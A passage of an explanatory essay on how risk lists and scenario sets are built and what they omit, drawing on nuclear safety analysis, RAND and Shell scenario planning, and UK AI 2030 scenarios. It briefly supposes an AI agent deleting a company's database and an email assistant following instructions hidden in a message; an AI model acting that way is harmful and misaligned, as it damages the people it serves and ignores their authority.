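# Which scenarios AI risk work writes, and what its threat models leave out

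## What does it mean for a list of risks or scenarios to be incomplete?

AI risk assessment means working out in advance how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. AI companies do it before they release a model, governments do it when they write rules, and researchers do it for both. Nearly all of them work from short lists. A company tests a new model for a handful of dangerous abilities, and a ministry planning for the next decade compares four or five scenarios. Whatever is left off these lists gets little further attention, so it matters how they are made and how much they miss. Engineers and planners faced the same problem long before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them, especially from people who analysed nuclear accidents.

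### The basic terms

A scenario is a description of a sequence of events, or of a state of the world, that someone uses to think about what could happen. It may include a probability but does not need one. An example is "An AI agent that looks after a company's servers deletes the customer database on a Friday night, and nobody notices until Monday."

A scenario set is the group of scenarios a study offers as its range of futures. The economist Anton Korinek based one on a single question, when artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) will arrive. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, his set has three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five.

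A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. It names the actor or system, the steps and the outcome. For example, a man with no laboratory training asks a chatbot for help, gets past the steps that would otherwise have stopped him, and releases a pathogen. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety discussion, calls a threat model a story of how a risk plays out. It also gives a more demanding definition from the researcher Rohin Shah, which combines an account of how people get to AGI with an account of how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to security engineering, where a threat model usually involves an adversary who means harm, so a team that uses this narrower sense will list no accidents.

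Hazard identification is the stage of a risk assessment that lists what could go wrong, before anyone judges likelihood or severity. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes this stage. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to first identify a model's "systemic risks", then analyse and evaluate them and decide whether the level of risk is acceptable. A company could begin the first step by writing down "helps attackers find software flaws" and "misleads users about medicines", without yet attaching numbers to either.

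A scenario differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, that can be checked against events. "There is a 30% chance of AGI before 2030" is a forecast. "Suppose AGI arrives in 2029: would the tax system cope?" uses a scenario, and the question can be worth asking even for someone who thinks 2029 unlikely. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because it tests a strategy against several futures instead of relying on one. A forecaster errs by giving low odds to what happens, while a set of scenarios fails when it includes nothing like what happens, because the plan was then never tested against such an event.

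### Risk as a set of triplets

The definition of risk that most of this work goes back to is itself a list. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took a risk analysis to be the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the set of them all:

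R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the company with the server agent, one row of the table might list a scenario (the agent deletes the database), its likelihood (1 in 200 per year) and its consequence (a $3 million loss). Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as the whole table, so an analyst who leaves out a row has got the risk wrong, even if the numbers in the other rows are good.

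Kaplan later made this explicit in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), a talk to risk analysts, by putting a small *c*, for "complete", after the closing bracket. He then softened the demand to all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". To find them, he advised writing down clearly how things go when everything goes to plan, then looking for points where events could depart from it. He conceded that this is "part science and a large part art".

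In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a pioneering attempt to calculate the probability of serious reactor accidents. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, one critic objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite, the study's list is finite, and the worrying scenarios are the ones the study missed. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete. They rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative also needs a risk analysis, and that analysis will have the same limitation. Their reply shows that every option has unlisted risks, but not that those risks are equally large. A type of power station with a century of operating records will probably hold fewer surprises than a new one.

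Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for an incomplete list was to add a row, number N+1, for every scenario not listed elsewhere. They called this the "other" category, and it makes the list logically complete by definition. TU Delft still teaches the method, and its online textbook chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes the N+1 scenario as often used. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that the extra row looks like a trick. It replaces the question of what you have not thought of with one that has a numerical answer, which is how much probability to give the "other" category.

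To answer it, they used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The fact that no scenario in the residual category has happened yet is always available as evidence, but its strength depends on the length of the record. If unlisted accidents occur at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). At a rate of 0.004, that chance is about 99% over three years, 30% over 300 years, and 2% over 1,000 years. Three years without such an accident therefore does little to distinguish a rate of 0.004 from zero.

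Kaplan and Garrick explain that an unlisted scenario can't have occurred, because the analysts would then have added it to the list. The zero in the last row, which counts occurrences of unlisted scenarios, is therefore true by definition. It would still be zero if analysts had added three scenarios after being surprised by them, though that list is plainly worse than one that never needed an addition. The number of late additions would be better evidence of how complete a list is, but Kaplan and Garrick's calculation doesn't use it.

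### Why the gap does not show

Suppose the scenarios on a list add up to 0.010 accidents a year, or one in 100 years, and the list accounts for 70% of the true rate. The true rate is then 0.010 / 0.70, or about 0.014 a year, which is one accident in 70 years. Readers can't work out this shortfall from the list alone, because the entries, their probabilities and their sum would look the same if the list accounted for 95% of the true rate, or 40%.

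| Share of the true total on the list | Listed rate per year | True rate per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.010 | 0.0105 | 95 years |
| 70% | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 70 years |
| 40% | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 40 years |

A list's completeness is the fraction of the total that it covers, and that total has to come from a source other than the list. The fraction also depends on whether one counts scenarios, accidents or damage. A list may contain nine of ten possible scenarios and still miss most of the accidents if the tenth is far more common than the others, or most of the damage if the tenth is far more harmful.

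Safety work on the listed scenarios increases the share of the total rate that the list leaves out. If engineers halve the rate of every listed scenario, the listed total falls from 0.010 to 0.005, and they will report a 50% improvement. The true rate falls from 0.0143 to 0.0093, which is only a 35% improvement, and the listed scenarios now account for only 54% of it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed WASH-1400 for the NRC. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building the diagrams of accident sequences on which the study relied. They said analysts should instead be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. They counted anything that changed the overall risk by a factor of two or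 more as significant.

To judge whether WASH-1400 met that standard, the group had to look outside the study, at the operating record. By 1978 the industry had several hundred reactor-years of experience. The group thought that if the study had missed some major accidents, their forerunners might have started to appear by then. Nobody had recognised one, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence about the sum of known and unknown sequences in such a complex machine.

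Seven specialists with a year to study the matter and a record of real accidents did not agree on the size of the gap. AI researchers have less evidence to use, and Touzet and colleagues name the lack of historical data among the reasons for the field's uncertainty. Estimating the gap by feel is also unreliable, because psychologists have found that people give "all other causes" too little probability when some causes have been removed from a list.

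### Four kinds of omission

Lists omit risks for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what can be done about the omission. NRC guidance divides the gaps in a plant's risk model into known and unknown ones. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts extreme surprises into events nobody knew about, events others knew about but the analysts did not, and events the analysts dismissed as too improbable. Kaplan and Garrick observe that each "scenario" on a list is really a category with many members. Together, these sources suggest four kinds of omission.

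An analyst can leave a risk out because it is outside the analysis's scope. The NRC gives the examples of a plant that has no earthquake analysis and a plant whose owners chose not to model accidents during shutdown. In AI, the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains. It therefore excludes harm from a program that only scores loan applications, however many people the program hurts. Limiting the scope this way isn't dishonest, but readers who see only the summary table may think it covers every risk.

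Other risks are missing because the analysts never thought of them. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to put his hand in his mailbox, because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake inside. The people who put the snake there knew about it, so this is a case of Aven's second type. Such cases are common. A team listing the hazards of an AI email assistant may never imagine that a stranger could hide instructions to the assistant in an incoming message, though a security specialist would have quickly named that hazard. Asking more people helps with such gaps, but not with events that no one has conceived of.

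A list can also be incomplete because someone considered a risk and discarded it. The NRC gives the example of fires started by earthquakes, which an analyst short of resources may leave out in the belief that they add very little to the total risk. Such beliefs can be wrong. After reading the outside comments on WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contribute negligibly to the total. An AI developer similarly discards a risk when it considers whether its model could help someone build a radiological weapon, then removes the entry because it decides the material is too hard to get. If the developer records its reasons, an outsider can at least check them.

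A risk absorbed into a broader label is the hardest omission to spot, because the label is on the list. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing somewhat different damage. "Cyber misuse" covers both a gang that locks up a hospital's computers and a government that secretly reads another government's mail for years. If the only test under that heading measures whether a model can write ransomware, the spying goes untested even though its label is on the list.

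The four are not always easy to tell apart. The NRC notes that risk models typically leave out the ageing of equipment and the effects of how a plant's organisation works. Everyone in the industry knows that equipment ages, but they have no agreed way to model it. Similarly, Touzet and colleagues find that which AI risks get quantified depends more on what researchers can measure than on any clear ranking of the risks. A risk left out for lack of a method fits best with those ruled out by scope, even if nobody wrote the scope down.

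The standard way to handle a known gap is a bounding analysis, in which the analyst assumes a deliberately pessimistic value for the missing item and shows that it still would not add much to the total. The NRC states that this works only for gaps the analyst knows about. For unknown gaps, it relies on measures such as safety margins, which means building the plant stronger than the calculations require.

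### What an omission costs, and why lists stay short

In practice, companies and regulators direct their work to the risks on the list. By CSET's account, the EU Code has a company repeat the cycle of analysis and mitigation until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk "across all identified risks". A risk that nobody identified cannot hold up a release. It gets no test and no budget for safeguards, and nobody has the job of noticing when it begins to happen. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to match its research, inspection and licensing effort to the risks that the analysis identified. That is sensible advice, but it also means that inspectors' time is not directed to risks the analysis missed.

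Listing a risk does not guarantee any of this. WASH-1400 found that small losses of coolant and human errors were important contributors to the risk, but three years later Lewis and colleagues complained that neither research nor regulatory priorities adequately reflected this finding. A risk missing from the list does not even get that recognition. Published AI risk scenarios could have this problem, since Touzet and colleagues judge that they are not yet comprehensive. They find that most scenarios concentrate on one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually do not cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

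Adding entries to an incomplete list soon becomes impractical. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that identified 14 factors that might shape the future of AI, with 47 possible values among them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, and the study kept four of them. Spending one minute on each scenario would take almost 29 years without a break. Convergence Analysis estimates that straightforward reasoning about every combination stops being practical at around four to six factors. A company that has to run a test and assign an engineer for each entry will reach that limit sooner.

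Engineers keep their lists short by choosing one scenario to represent a whole set, which Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* calls a reference accident scenario. This deliberately groups the other scenarios under a broader label, and whether that does any harm depends on how well the chosen one represents them. For example, sprinklers sized for the reference fire will control the other fires in the set only if none of them burns much hotter.

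## How did RAND and Shell decide which futures to write about?

American military planners in the 1950s had no past thermonuclear wars to study, whereas an engineer choosing a reference fire can look at the records of thousands of real ones. Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of an Air Force project, dealt with the lack of evidence by writing short stories about how such a war might begin. The oil company Shell took up his method in the late 1960s, and Shell's version is the one that spread. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or derived from Shell's process.

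### Kahn's stories about nuclear war

Kahn worked with computers before he turned to stories. He joined RAND in 1947 and became an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of an event by running random trials. For instance, one can estimate the chance of winning at solitaire by playing a thousand games and counting the wins. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts that Kahn later grew uneasy with the technique. Analysts had to simplify a problem before they could simulate it, and Kahn thought the simplification often lost so much that an intuitive judgement about the real problem would have been more valuable.

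In a 1957 RAND survey, he and Irwin Mann separated two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty concerns chance variation, such as how many missiles in a hundred will fail to launch, and a computer handles it well. Random trials cannot settle what they called "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. Their example was the value people put on civilian and military lives, or on friendly and enemy ones.

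Kahn developed scenarios for this second kind. He defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "in more or less detail some hypothetical sequence of events". He wanted it to show how a situation could come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The business journalist Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, credits the name "scenario" to Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn spent time with in California.

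Galison's *The Future of Scenarios* reprints one of these stories. A general assures the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that a surprise attack on the United States has a good chance of going unpunished. Khrushchev is not convinced. He imagines telephoning the order to fire and the officer pretending that the line is bad. The joke is useful because a calculation of missiles, targets and warning times might favour the attack while leaving out the possibility that an officer would pretend not to hear the order. Other scenarios opened role-playing exercises. In one, a nuclear weapon explodes at an Air Force base near Mobile, Alabama, and kills 50,000 people. The president learns that the location fits an accident or sabotage and that an enemy bomb is unlikely, and the players have to decide what to do.

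Galison finds that such scenarios have an apocalyptic setting, a lot of specific detail, and some part of reality stretched to its extreme. These features make a story easy to remember. They are also much better suited to futures in which a few leaders make decisions under pressure than to slow deterioration.

Kahn made up his scenarios and was open about it. A 1963 report for the Pentagon's research agency suggested that an analyst could extend a present trend, start with the actors and look for surroundings to put them in, or pick a desired future and work backwards. In practice, the client's problem set the subject and the analyst imagined the rest. Kahn sorted the results into families labeled with Greek letters, one "mostly peaceful and prosperous" and another full of structural stresses. The report's methods help an analyst produce another future but give no way to check what the collection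 still lacks. RAND later went back to computers to generate futures in bulk.

### The 1967 exercise and its two worlds

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the same approach to a wider market. From 1964, companies could pay between $5,000 and $25,000 to join its Futures Program, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first to join. Once it had corporate clients, Hudson's staff wrote about what business would be like in the year 2000 as well as about war.

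Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener centred this work on a "Standard World", which they built on 13 long-running trends, including technical innovation and population growth. In this world growth continues, and technology overcomes poverty and scarcity. They also wrote "Canonical Variations", in which the world becomes more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. They called the Standard World "surprise-free", but added that 33 years without many surprises would itself be very surprising. So they expected their central future to be wrong in important ways, but still used it as the baseline for the others.

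Two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a Hudson exercise in 1967. Shell had good reason to send them because its computer system for financial planning covered only six years, while many of its commitments ran much longer, and the system's forecasts were often wrong even within the six years. Andersson (2021) reports in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history that draws on Shell's scenario papers in Oxford, that the exercise was meant to test "the viability of a 'growth forever' idea". Hudson's scenarios varied raw materials, politics, cultural values and international relations, and the results amounted to two worlds.

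In the "standard" world, free trade and markets bring harmony. In the "world of internal contradictions", tensions rise, countries protect their own industries and governments direct more of the economy. Shell's planners renamed the standard world the "Belle Époque", after the prosperous years before the First World War, and kept the other world's name.

They also rewrote both worlds around oil. In Shell's Belle Époque, there is no general shortage of raw materials, developing countries are frustrated but powerless, and multinational companies dominate trade and industry by the end of the century. In Shell's world of internal contradictions, politics limits the supply of oil, Western governments respond with regulation, and the big oil companies decline and die as the big coal companies had. Andersson finds that this second story persuaded people at Shell that the company had to cultivate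 governments much more carefully.

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) dates both worlds to the mid-1970s, when Shell's planners developed them into full scenarios with political and social analysis. In 1979 two members of the planning staff published them again, renaming the Belle Époque "Business Expands". Fosbrook considers that version essentially a copy of Hudson's.

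The world of internal contradictions turned out to be half right. Producing countries took control of the oil in the 1970s, and Western governments considered taking over or bypassing the oil companies. But the companies made such large profits from the higher price that people spoke of the "OPEC gift". Neither world allowed for the possibility that the oil companies would lose control of the oil and make more money than before.

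### The Rapids, and what Wack claimed for them

By Andersson's account, Shell's planning department, Group Planning, began work in 1971 on the "Rapids", the scenarios that made Shell famous. The name came from a comparison of the oil business to a boat leaving calm water. In the Rapids, nationalist and protectionist governments disrupt the flow of oil from well to customer, and the earlier stability does not return. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) becomes an odd ally of Western governments and environmentalists, as all of them now favour conserving oil.

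Shell's planners also looked for OPEC's weak points. Some members, such as Saudi Arabia, earned more from oil than their economies could absorb, so they had a reason to leave it in the ground. Others needed more money than their smaller fields could bring in. The planners expected these differences to break OPEC eventually and thought Shell could exploit them in the meantime. They concluded that Africa, and the Niger Delta in particular, was a better place to look for oil than the Middle East.

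In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios in a three-hour performance, according to Shell's book celebrating 40 years of its scenario work. The book quotes a warning from that year that a sharp price rise could come "at any moment in the next few years". In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and crude rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. Wack claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that the Rapids scenarios of 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee this. Shell's book goes further and credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains, from refineries and installations that the company sold or chose not to replace.

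The 1972 warning counts in Wack's favour, and so does the fact that Shell gave its early scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to OPEC. But a study at BP had also predicted that OPEC would restrict supply. According to Kleiner, Wack and Newland believed that everybody in the industry knew the old order was ending but that nobody was prepared to act. If so, Shell's advantage was that it prepared for an event its rivals could also see coming.

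The scenarios also covered a wide range of oil prices. Fosbrook describes one in which the price rose slowly, one in which it crashed, and one in which it rose fast and stayed high. A set like that has a good chance of including whatever the price does next, so a match is little evidence of foresight unless the planners said beforehand which scenario they believed. Kleiner writes that they did, and that Wack and Newland thought only a miracle could prevent a crisis, but he was writing 30 years later.

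Even the date of the Rapids is in doubt. Andersson follows Wack in placing them before the embargo, while Cornelius and colleagues say they emerged in 1974 to describe the upheaval that followed it. If the Rapids date from 1974, the planners can't have used them to foresee the 1973 shock. The six scenarios of 1972 existed either way, so this doesn't refute Wack's claim, but people telling the story later could easily have confused what the planners wrote before the shock with what they wrote after it.

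Many of the accounts also come from the same writer. Fosbrook traces the legend of Wack to Kleiner, who published an early account of him in 1989 and then ghost-wrote books for two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. A reader who finds the story in several books may therefore think the accounts are independent. Citing former Shell insiders, Fosbrook calls it an urban legend that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and considers the link between scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. "Urban legend" seems too harsh if Shell quotes its 1972 warning correctly, but the doubt about financial success seems fair, since Shell sold or kept refineries for many reasons.

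Andersson disagrees with Wack mostly about what the scenarios were for. She regards the story of Shell's foresight as part of a mythology, and argues from the internal papers that Shell used scenarios mainly to project a future in which big oil companies still had a respected place. The planners wrote of creating a *Lichtbild*, an inner image of the company's future success, which they could pass on to managers. Wack might have accepted part of this, because he said the purpose of planning was to change the "mental map" of decision makers. He thought the new map was closer to reality, while Andersson argues that it mainly served Shell's interests, though both could be true of the same scenario.

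### How the two traditions differ

| | Kahn at RAND and Hudson | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The US military, then other government agencies and paying companies | Shell's own managing directors and operating companies |
| Probability | No calculated odds, but a central world that was likelier than its variations | No odds and, as a rule, no favourite |
| Time horizon | From a single crisis to 33 years | Typically 15 to 30 years |
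| Test of success | Did it stretch the client's imagination? | Did it change how managers saw their business? |

Wilkinson and Kupers draw a sharper contrast on probability. They write that American planners came to attach likelihoods to their scenarios, while a French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Wack and Newland, they write, rejected both approaches and asked only that a scenario be plausible. The description of American planners fits some of Kahn's successors better than Kahn, who had turned to stories because he distrusted calculated odds. Shell did not always follow Wack and Newland's rule. In 2008 it published two energy scenarios, "Scramble" and "Blueprints", and openly supported the second.

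Neither test of success measures whether the scenarios covered the important futures. Kahn told one seminar audience that he wanted to shock them, and a scenario can do that even if a more important one is missing. Clients judged the work by its usefulness. Fosbrook cites a 1968 magazine report that, of 11 contracts Hudson carried out for the Office of Civil Defense, seven led to work that was less useful than expected or needed major revision. But a client can notice a disappointing report far more easily than a future that nobody wrote about.

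### What Shell's scenarios left out

The biggest gap in Shell's scenarios was the environmental effect of burning fossil fuels, the company's own product. Andersson found almost no mention of it in the archive and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s.

Shell's planners did write about environmentalism. A 1979 Group Planning paper, "Societal Aspects of Large Industrial Projects", discusses protests against drilling and other large projects, and how to calm them by involving local people early. The Shell staff who republished the two worlds that year listed the environmental movement among the social influences on business, but the entry was about protesters and contained nothing about the atmosphere.

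Some people at Shell knew more about the climate than the scenarios contained. A confidential 1988 report described profound disturbances to the climate from burning fossil fuels and suggested using scenarios to study them. Andersson's text credits the report to Group Planning, but her footnote names Shell's Greenhouse Effect Working Group. The report is not in the scenario archive. DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023), an article based on newly discovered company documents, found that in the 1970s and early 1980s Shell already knew more about the greenhouse effect than it admitted in public.

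Shell's scenario team finally took up sustainability in the mid-1980s, when Lo van Wachem, the chairman of Shell's managing directors, told it to consider how concern about the subject would affect the energy business. Wilkinson and Kupers say the process took years. One result was a 1989 scenario called "Sustainable World", in which the environment dominates politics and the energy business grows slowly.

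Andersson does not claim that the planners suppressed anything. She writes that the archive neither shows nor rules out that Shell tried to dismiss early climate warnings. Former members of the scenario team gave the archive to Oxford, so a subject missing from it may still have come up elsewhere in the company.

Shell's scenarios developed another gap in the 1990s. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked at Shell as economists, describe how its planners came to see free markets, globalisation and new technology as unstoppable, an idea they shortened to TINA, for "There Is No Alternative". In the 1995 scenarios, the planners no longer considered whether the world would accept these forces, only which way of accepting them would work best. "Just Do It!" relied on individual enterprise, and "Da Wo" on community and government. Both 1998 scenarios started from "Just Do It!" alone.

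Shortly afterwards, violent anti-globalisation protests disrupted the world trade talks in Seattle, and the planners had trouble fitting them into either scenario. Managers had chosen between two futures each time, but both came from a single branch of the previous set, so the range had narrowed without appearing to.

Cornelius and colleagues write that Shell had underestimated the importance of the backlash against globalisation, the rise of China and the new scale of terrorism. Shell's anniversary book, published some years later, lists terrorism and globalisation among the things that scenarios had prepared the company for.

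### The fires that war planners did not count

Nuclear planning also had a large omission, and it came from the calculations, which looked like the most rigorous part of the work. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the scholar Lynn Eden asked why US war planners estimated the damage from nuclear weapons by blast alone for half a century, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She wrote about the military planners and damage analysts who prepared for nuclear war, not only those at RAND.

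Eden traces the omission of fire damage to the Second World War, when American air planners wanted to destroy particular factories and installations with high explosives and recruited people who understood how structures fail. After the war, analysts used the same kind of expertise to develop methods for predicting what nuclear weapons would do. They believed they could not predict fire damage because it seemed to depend too much on the weather and on what was there to burn. They therefore put much less effort into learning how to predict it, and continued to leave it out of their calculations. Reactor analysts leave out the ageing of equipment for much the same reason.

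If fire destroys a district well beyond the reach of the blast, an estimate based on blast will understate how many people an attack would kill, possibly by a lot. It may also lead planners to assign more weapons than the target requires. In 1957, Kahn and Mann had warned RAND's analysts about "modelism", a fondness for the model that leads people away from the untidy problem in the world. Their warning was about computers and game theory, but a damage table can have the same effect.

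### The defence: scenarios are for changing minds

Shell's planners can answer complaints about gaps by saying that they never set out to cover every future. Wilkinson, a former member of the scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, say that in the early years Wack included any scenario that logic could not rule out, which produced too many to be useful. The team cut the number from six or seven to three, and from 1989 it usually wrote two, because managers who saw three tended to settle on the middle one. In their view, two good stories make a manager more open to other possibilities without being overwhelming.

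Cornelius and colleagues say that accuracy is "only of secondary importance". They care most that planners identify the forces at work and that the client understands them. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reviews 50 years of scenario work at Shell and elsewhere. Jefferson writes that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, but that alternative scenarios can help to bring out opportunities and challenges.

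Kleiner's account of one of his own failures supports them. During the dot-com boom, he helped an internet service provider write four scenarios. Three were optimistic, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously. The company built up no cash reserves and no longer exists. A longer list of scenarios would not have saved it, because the right one was already on the list. Shell's managers also largely ignored their company's scenarios in the 1980s, and Kleiner thinks that paying more attention might have spared Shell some very expensive investments.

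But the people who make this defence also cite the 1973 oil shock as proof that scenarios work. Cornelius and colleagues write that Shell's record of anticipating big changes "substantially enhanced the credibility" of the method inside the company. If accuracy is secondary, anticipating the oil shock should count no more in the method's favour than the misses of the 1990s count against it.

After the disappointments of the 1980s, Shell's new head of scenarios, Kees van der Heijden, began to interview the company's leaders at length about their concerns and hopes. His successor held more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. The interviews made the scenarios more relevant and harder to ignore, but they also meant that the work started from what executives already had on their minds. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies which found that formal foresight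 work improves a company's ability to perceive and respond to change. But a company that gets better at noticing change in general can still miss the change that matters most.

### Client, tools or authors?

One way to find the source of an omission is to check whether the method could have handled the missing subject. Shell's method could handle almost anything, including climate change. In 1977 the team wrote a scenario in which President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restores confidence in the world economy, and it turned to sustainability once the chairman asked for it. The client's interest therefore best explains why the team had left out climate change. The planners need not have covered anything up. Their job was to write about threats to Shell, and they had little reason to see carbon dioxide as one until regulation became a threat. Even the 1988 report, which took the climate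 seriously, gave space to Shell's reputation and to pressure groups.

The planners' tools explain better than their interests why they left fire out of their damage estimates. They wanted to know what their weapons would destroy, and they had numbers for blast but none they trusted for fire. An air force that wants a bigger arsenal gains from underrating each bomb, so interest may have helped the omission last, but Eden attributes it mainly to expertise and routine.

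TINA belongs somewhere in between. Shell built each set of scenarios on one branch of the previous set, which narrowed the range, and as a multinational company it was unlikely to object to assuming that globalisation would continue.

Andersson thinks the client's interest also shaped the form of the scenarios. She argues that from 1967 onwards they always set a harmonious world of markets against a world of decline under state control. This describes the first pair well but fits some later scenarios badly. In the "Dirigiste Solution" of 1973, governments intervene in energy markets with public support, and in Sustainable World, strict environmental treaties coexist with a resilient economy.

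Scenarios also reflect the worries of the people who write them, as a later use of Kahn's method shows. In 1989 a group of futurists helped the US Department of Energy work out how people might accidentally dig into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico during the next 10,000 years. Galison describes the ten stories they wrote, which run from 2091 to the 13th millennium. In the first, a feminist mining company reads the warning signs and does not believe them. In the second, a cult that takes its ideas from philosophers of science digs for sacred scrolls. The department had asked for any way that people might break in, and the method allowed all ten stories, so the writers' own worries determined the order, and a group of oil drillers would probably have put a story about drilling first.

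## How does a wide range of possible futures become four or five scenarios?

The futurists who imagined people breaking into the New Mexico waste store could start from any idea, but groups that write AI scenarios today are often more systematic. They list the factors that could shape the future, give each factor a few possible values, and combine the values into dozens or hundreds of candidate futures. They then discard nearly all of these in several steps, and a risk can drop out at any step.

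### Crossing the axes

The simplest procedure is the two-by-two matrix. A team picks the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, and names two extremes for each. Each factor becomes an axis of uncertainty, and crossing the axes gives four boxes. If a ministry picks the pace of AI progress (slow or fast) and access to the best models (a few companies or anyone), its boxes are slow and closed, slow and open, fast and closed, and fast and open. The team then writes a scenario for each box.

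The team has set aside every factor on its list except the two it chose as axes. The matrix still looks complete because its four boxes contain every combination of those two. If the team considered whether governments will cooperate but didn't choose that as an axis, it gives cooperation whatever value suits each story.

More axes reduce this problem, but each added axis doubles the number of combinations. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes an exercise with four axes: whether AI governance is coordinated or fragmented, whether markets or governments drive research, whether AI progress is exponential or logarithmic, and whether AI automates human work or augments it. These allow 16 combinations.

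Teams with this many axes often use morphological analysis. They take the values two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future. If not, they strike out every combination that contains the pair. Five two-ended axes give 32 combinations, and each pair appears in eight of them. Ruling out one pair therefore removes a quarter of the candidates, which saves a lot of work but discards possible futures if the judgement is wrong.

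### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used this method in 2023 to write scenarios for AI in 2030. It worked quickly because the results had to feed into the AI Safety Summit that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (Government Office for Science, 2025) records the steps, so readers can see where each kind of omission could have entered.

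Some omissions came from the scope. The Office left out any new action by the UK government, so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it spoke to thought good outcomes would require government action.

The Office drew up a list of 27 uncertain factors from desk research and workshops. A factor that nobody thought of at this step had little chance of getting in later. The Office also listed some trends it considered more certain, such as a few companies staying at or near the frontier of AI, and assumed them in every scenario. Assuming a trend in effect discards the alternative, so if the trend breaks, all five scenarios will be wrong in the same way.

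The Office then grouped the 27 factors into five axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. If each factor had only two values, the 27 would combine in about 134 million ways, while five axes with two ends each combine in 32. Merging the factors under broader labels therefore removed far more possibilities than all the later steps together. For example, the high end of the capability axis describes AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and can act in the physical world, so an AI that does brilliant research but can't control a robot fits neither end. The Office put "level of AI misuse" under use, but neither end of that axis mentions misuse. It called the pairs of extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to reach a manageable number.

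Next, the Office tested each extreme against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which cut the 32 to 13. Experts then voted on the 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting enough. At either step, a team can wrongly discard a future it has considered. A vote on individual scenarios also does not compare the 1,287 sets of five that 13 scenarios can form, so if most voters prefer dramatic futures, the winners may resemble each other.

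Finally, the Office wrote a narrative for each scenario and scored the scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. The narratives restored some of what the grouping had removed. For example, misuse plays a large part in two of the five narratives.

The Government Office for Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), keeps the earlier method and makes labour displacement a separate axis. Its six axes, each with two ends, give 64 combinations. The Office rewrote all five scenarios, but four have a named predecessor in the 2023 set. This may mean that the first set was good. But Shell's planners also built new scenarios on old ones in the 1990s, and the range of futures they covered narrowed without anybody noticing.

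Users can shorten the list again. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used three of the five, leaving out both scenarios in which AI progress slows.

### Leaving out a future that is likely

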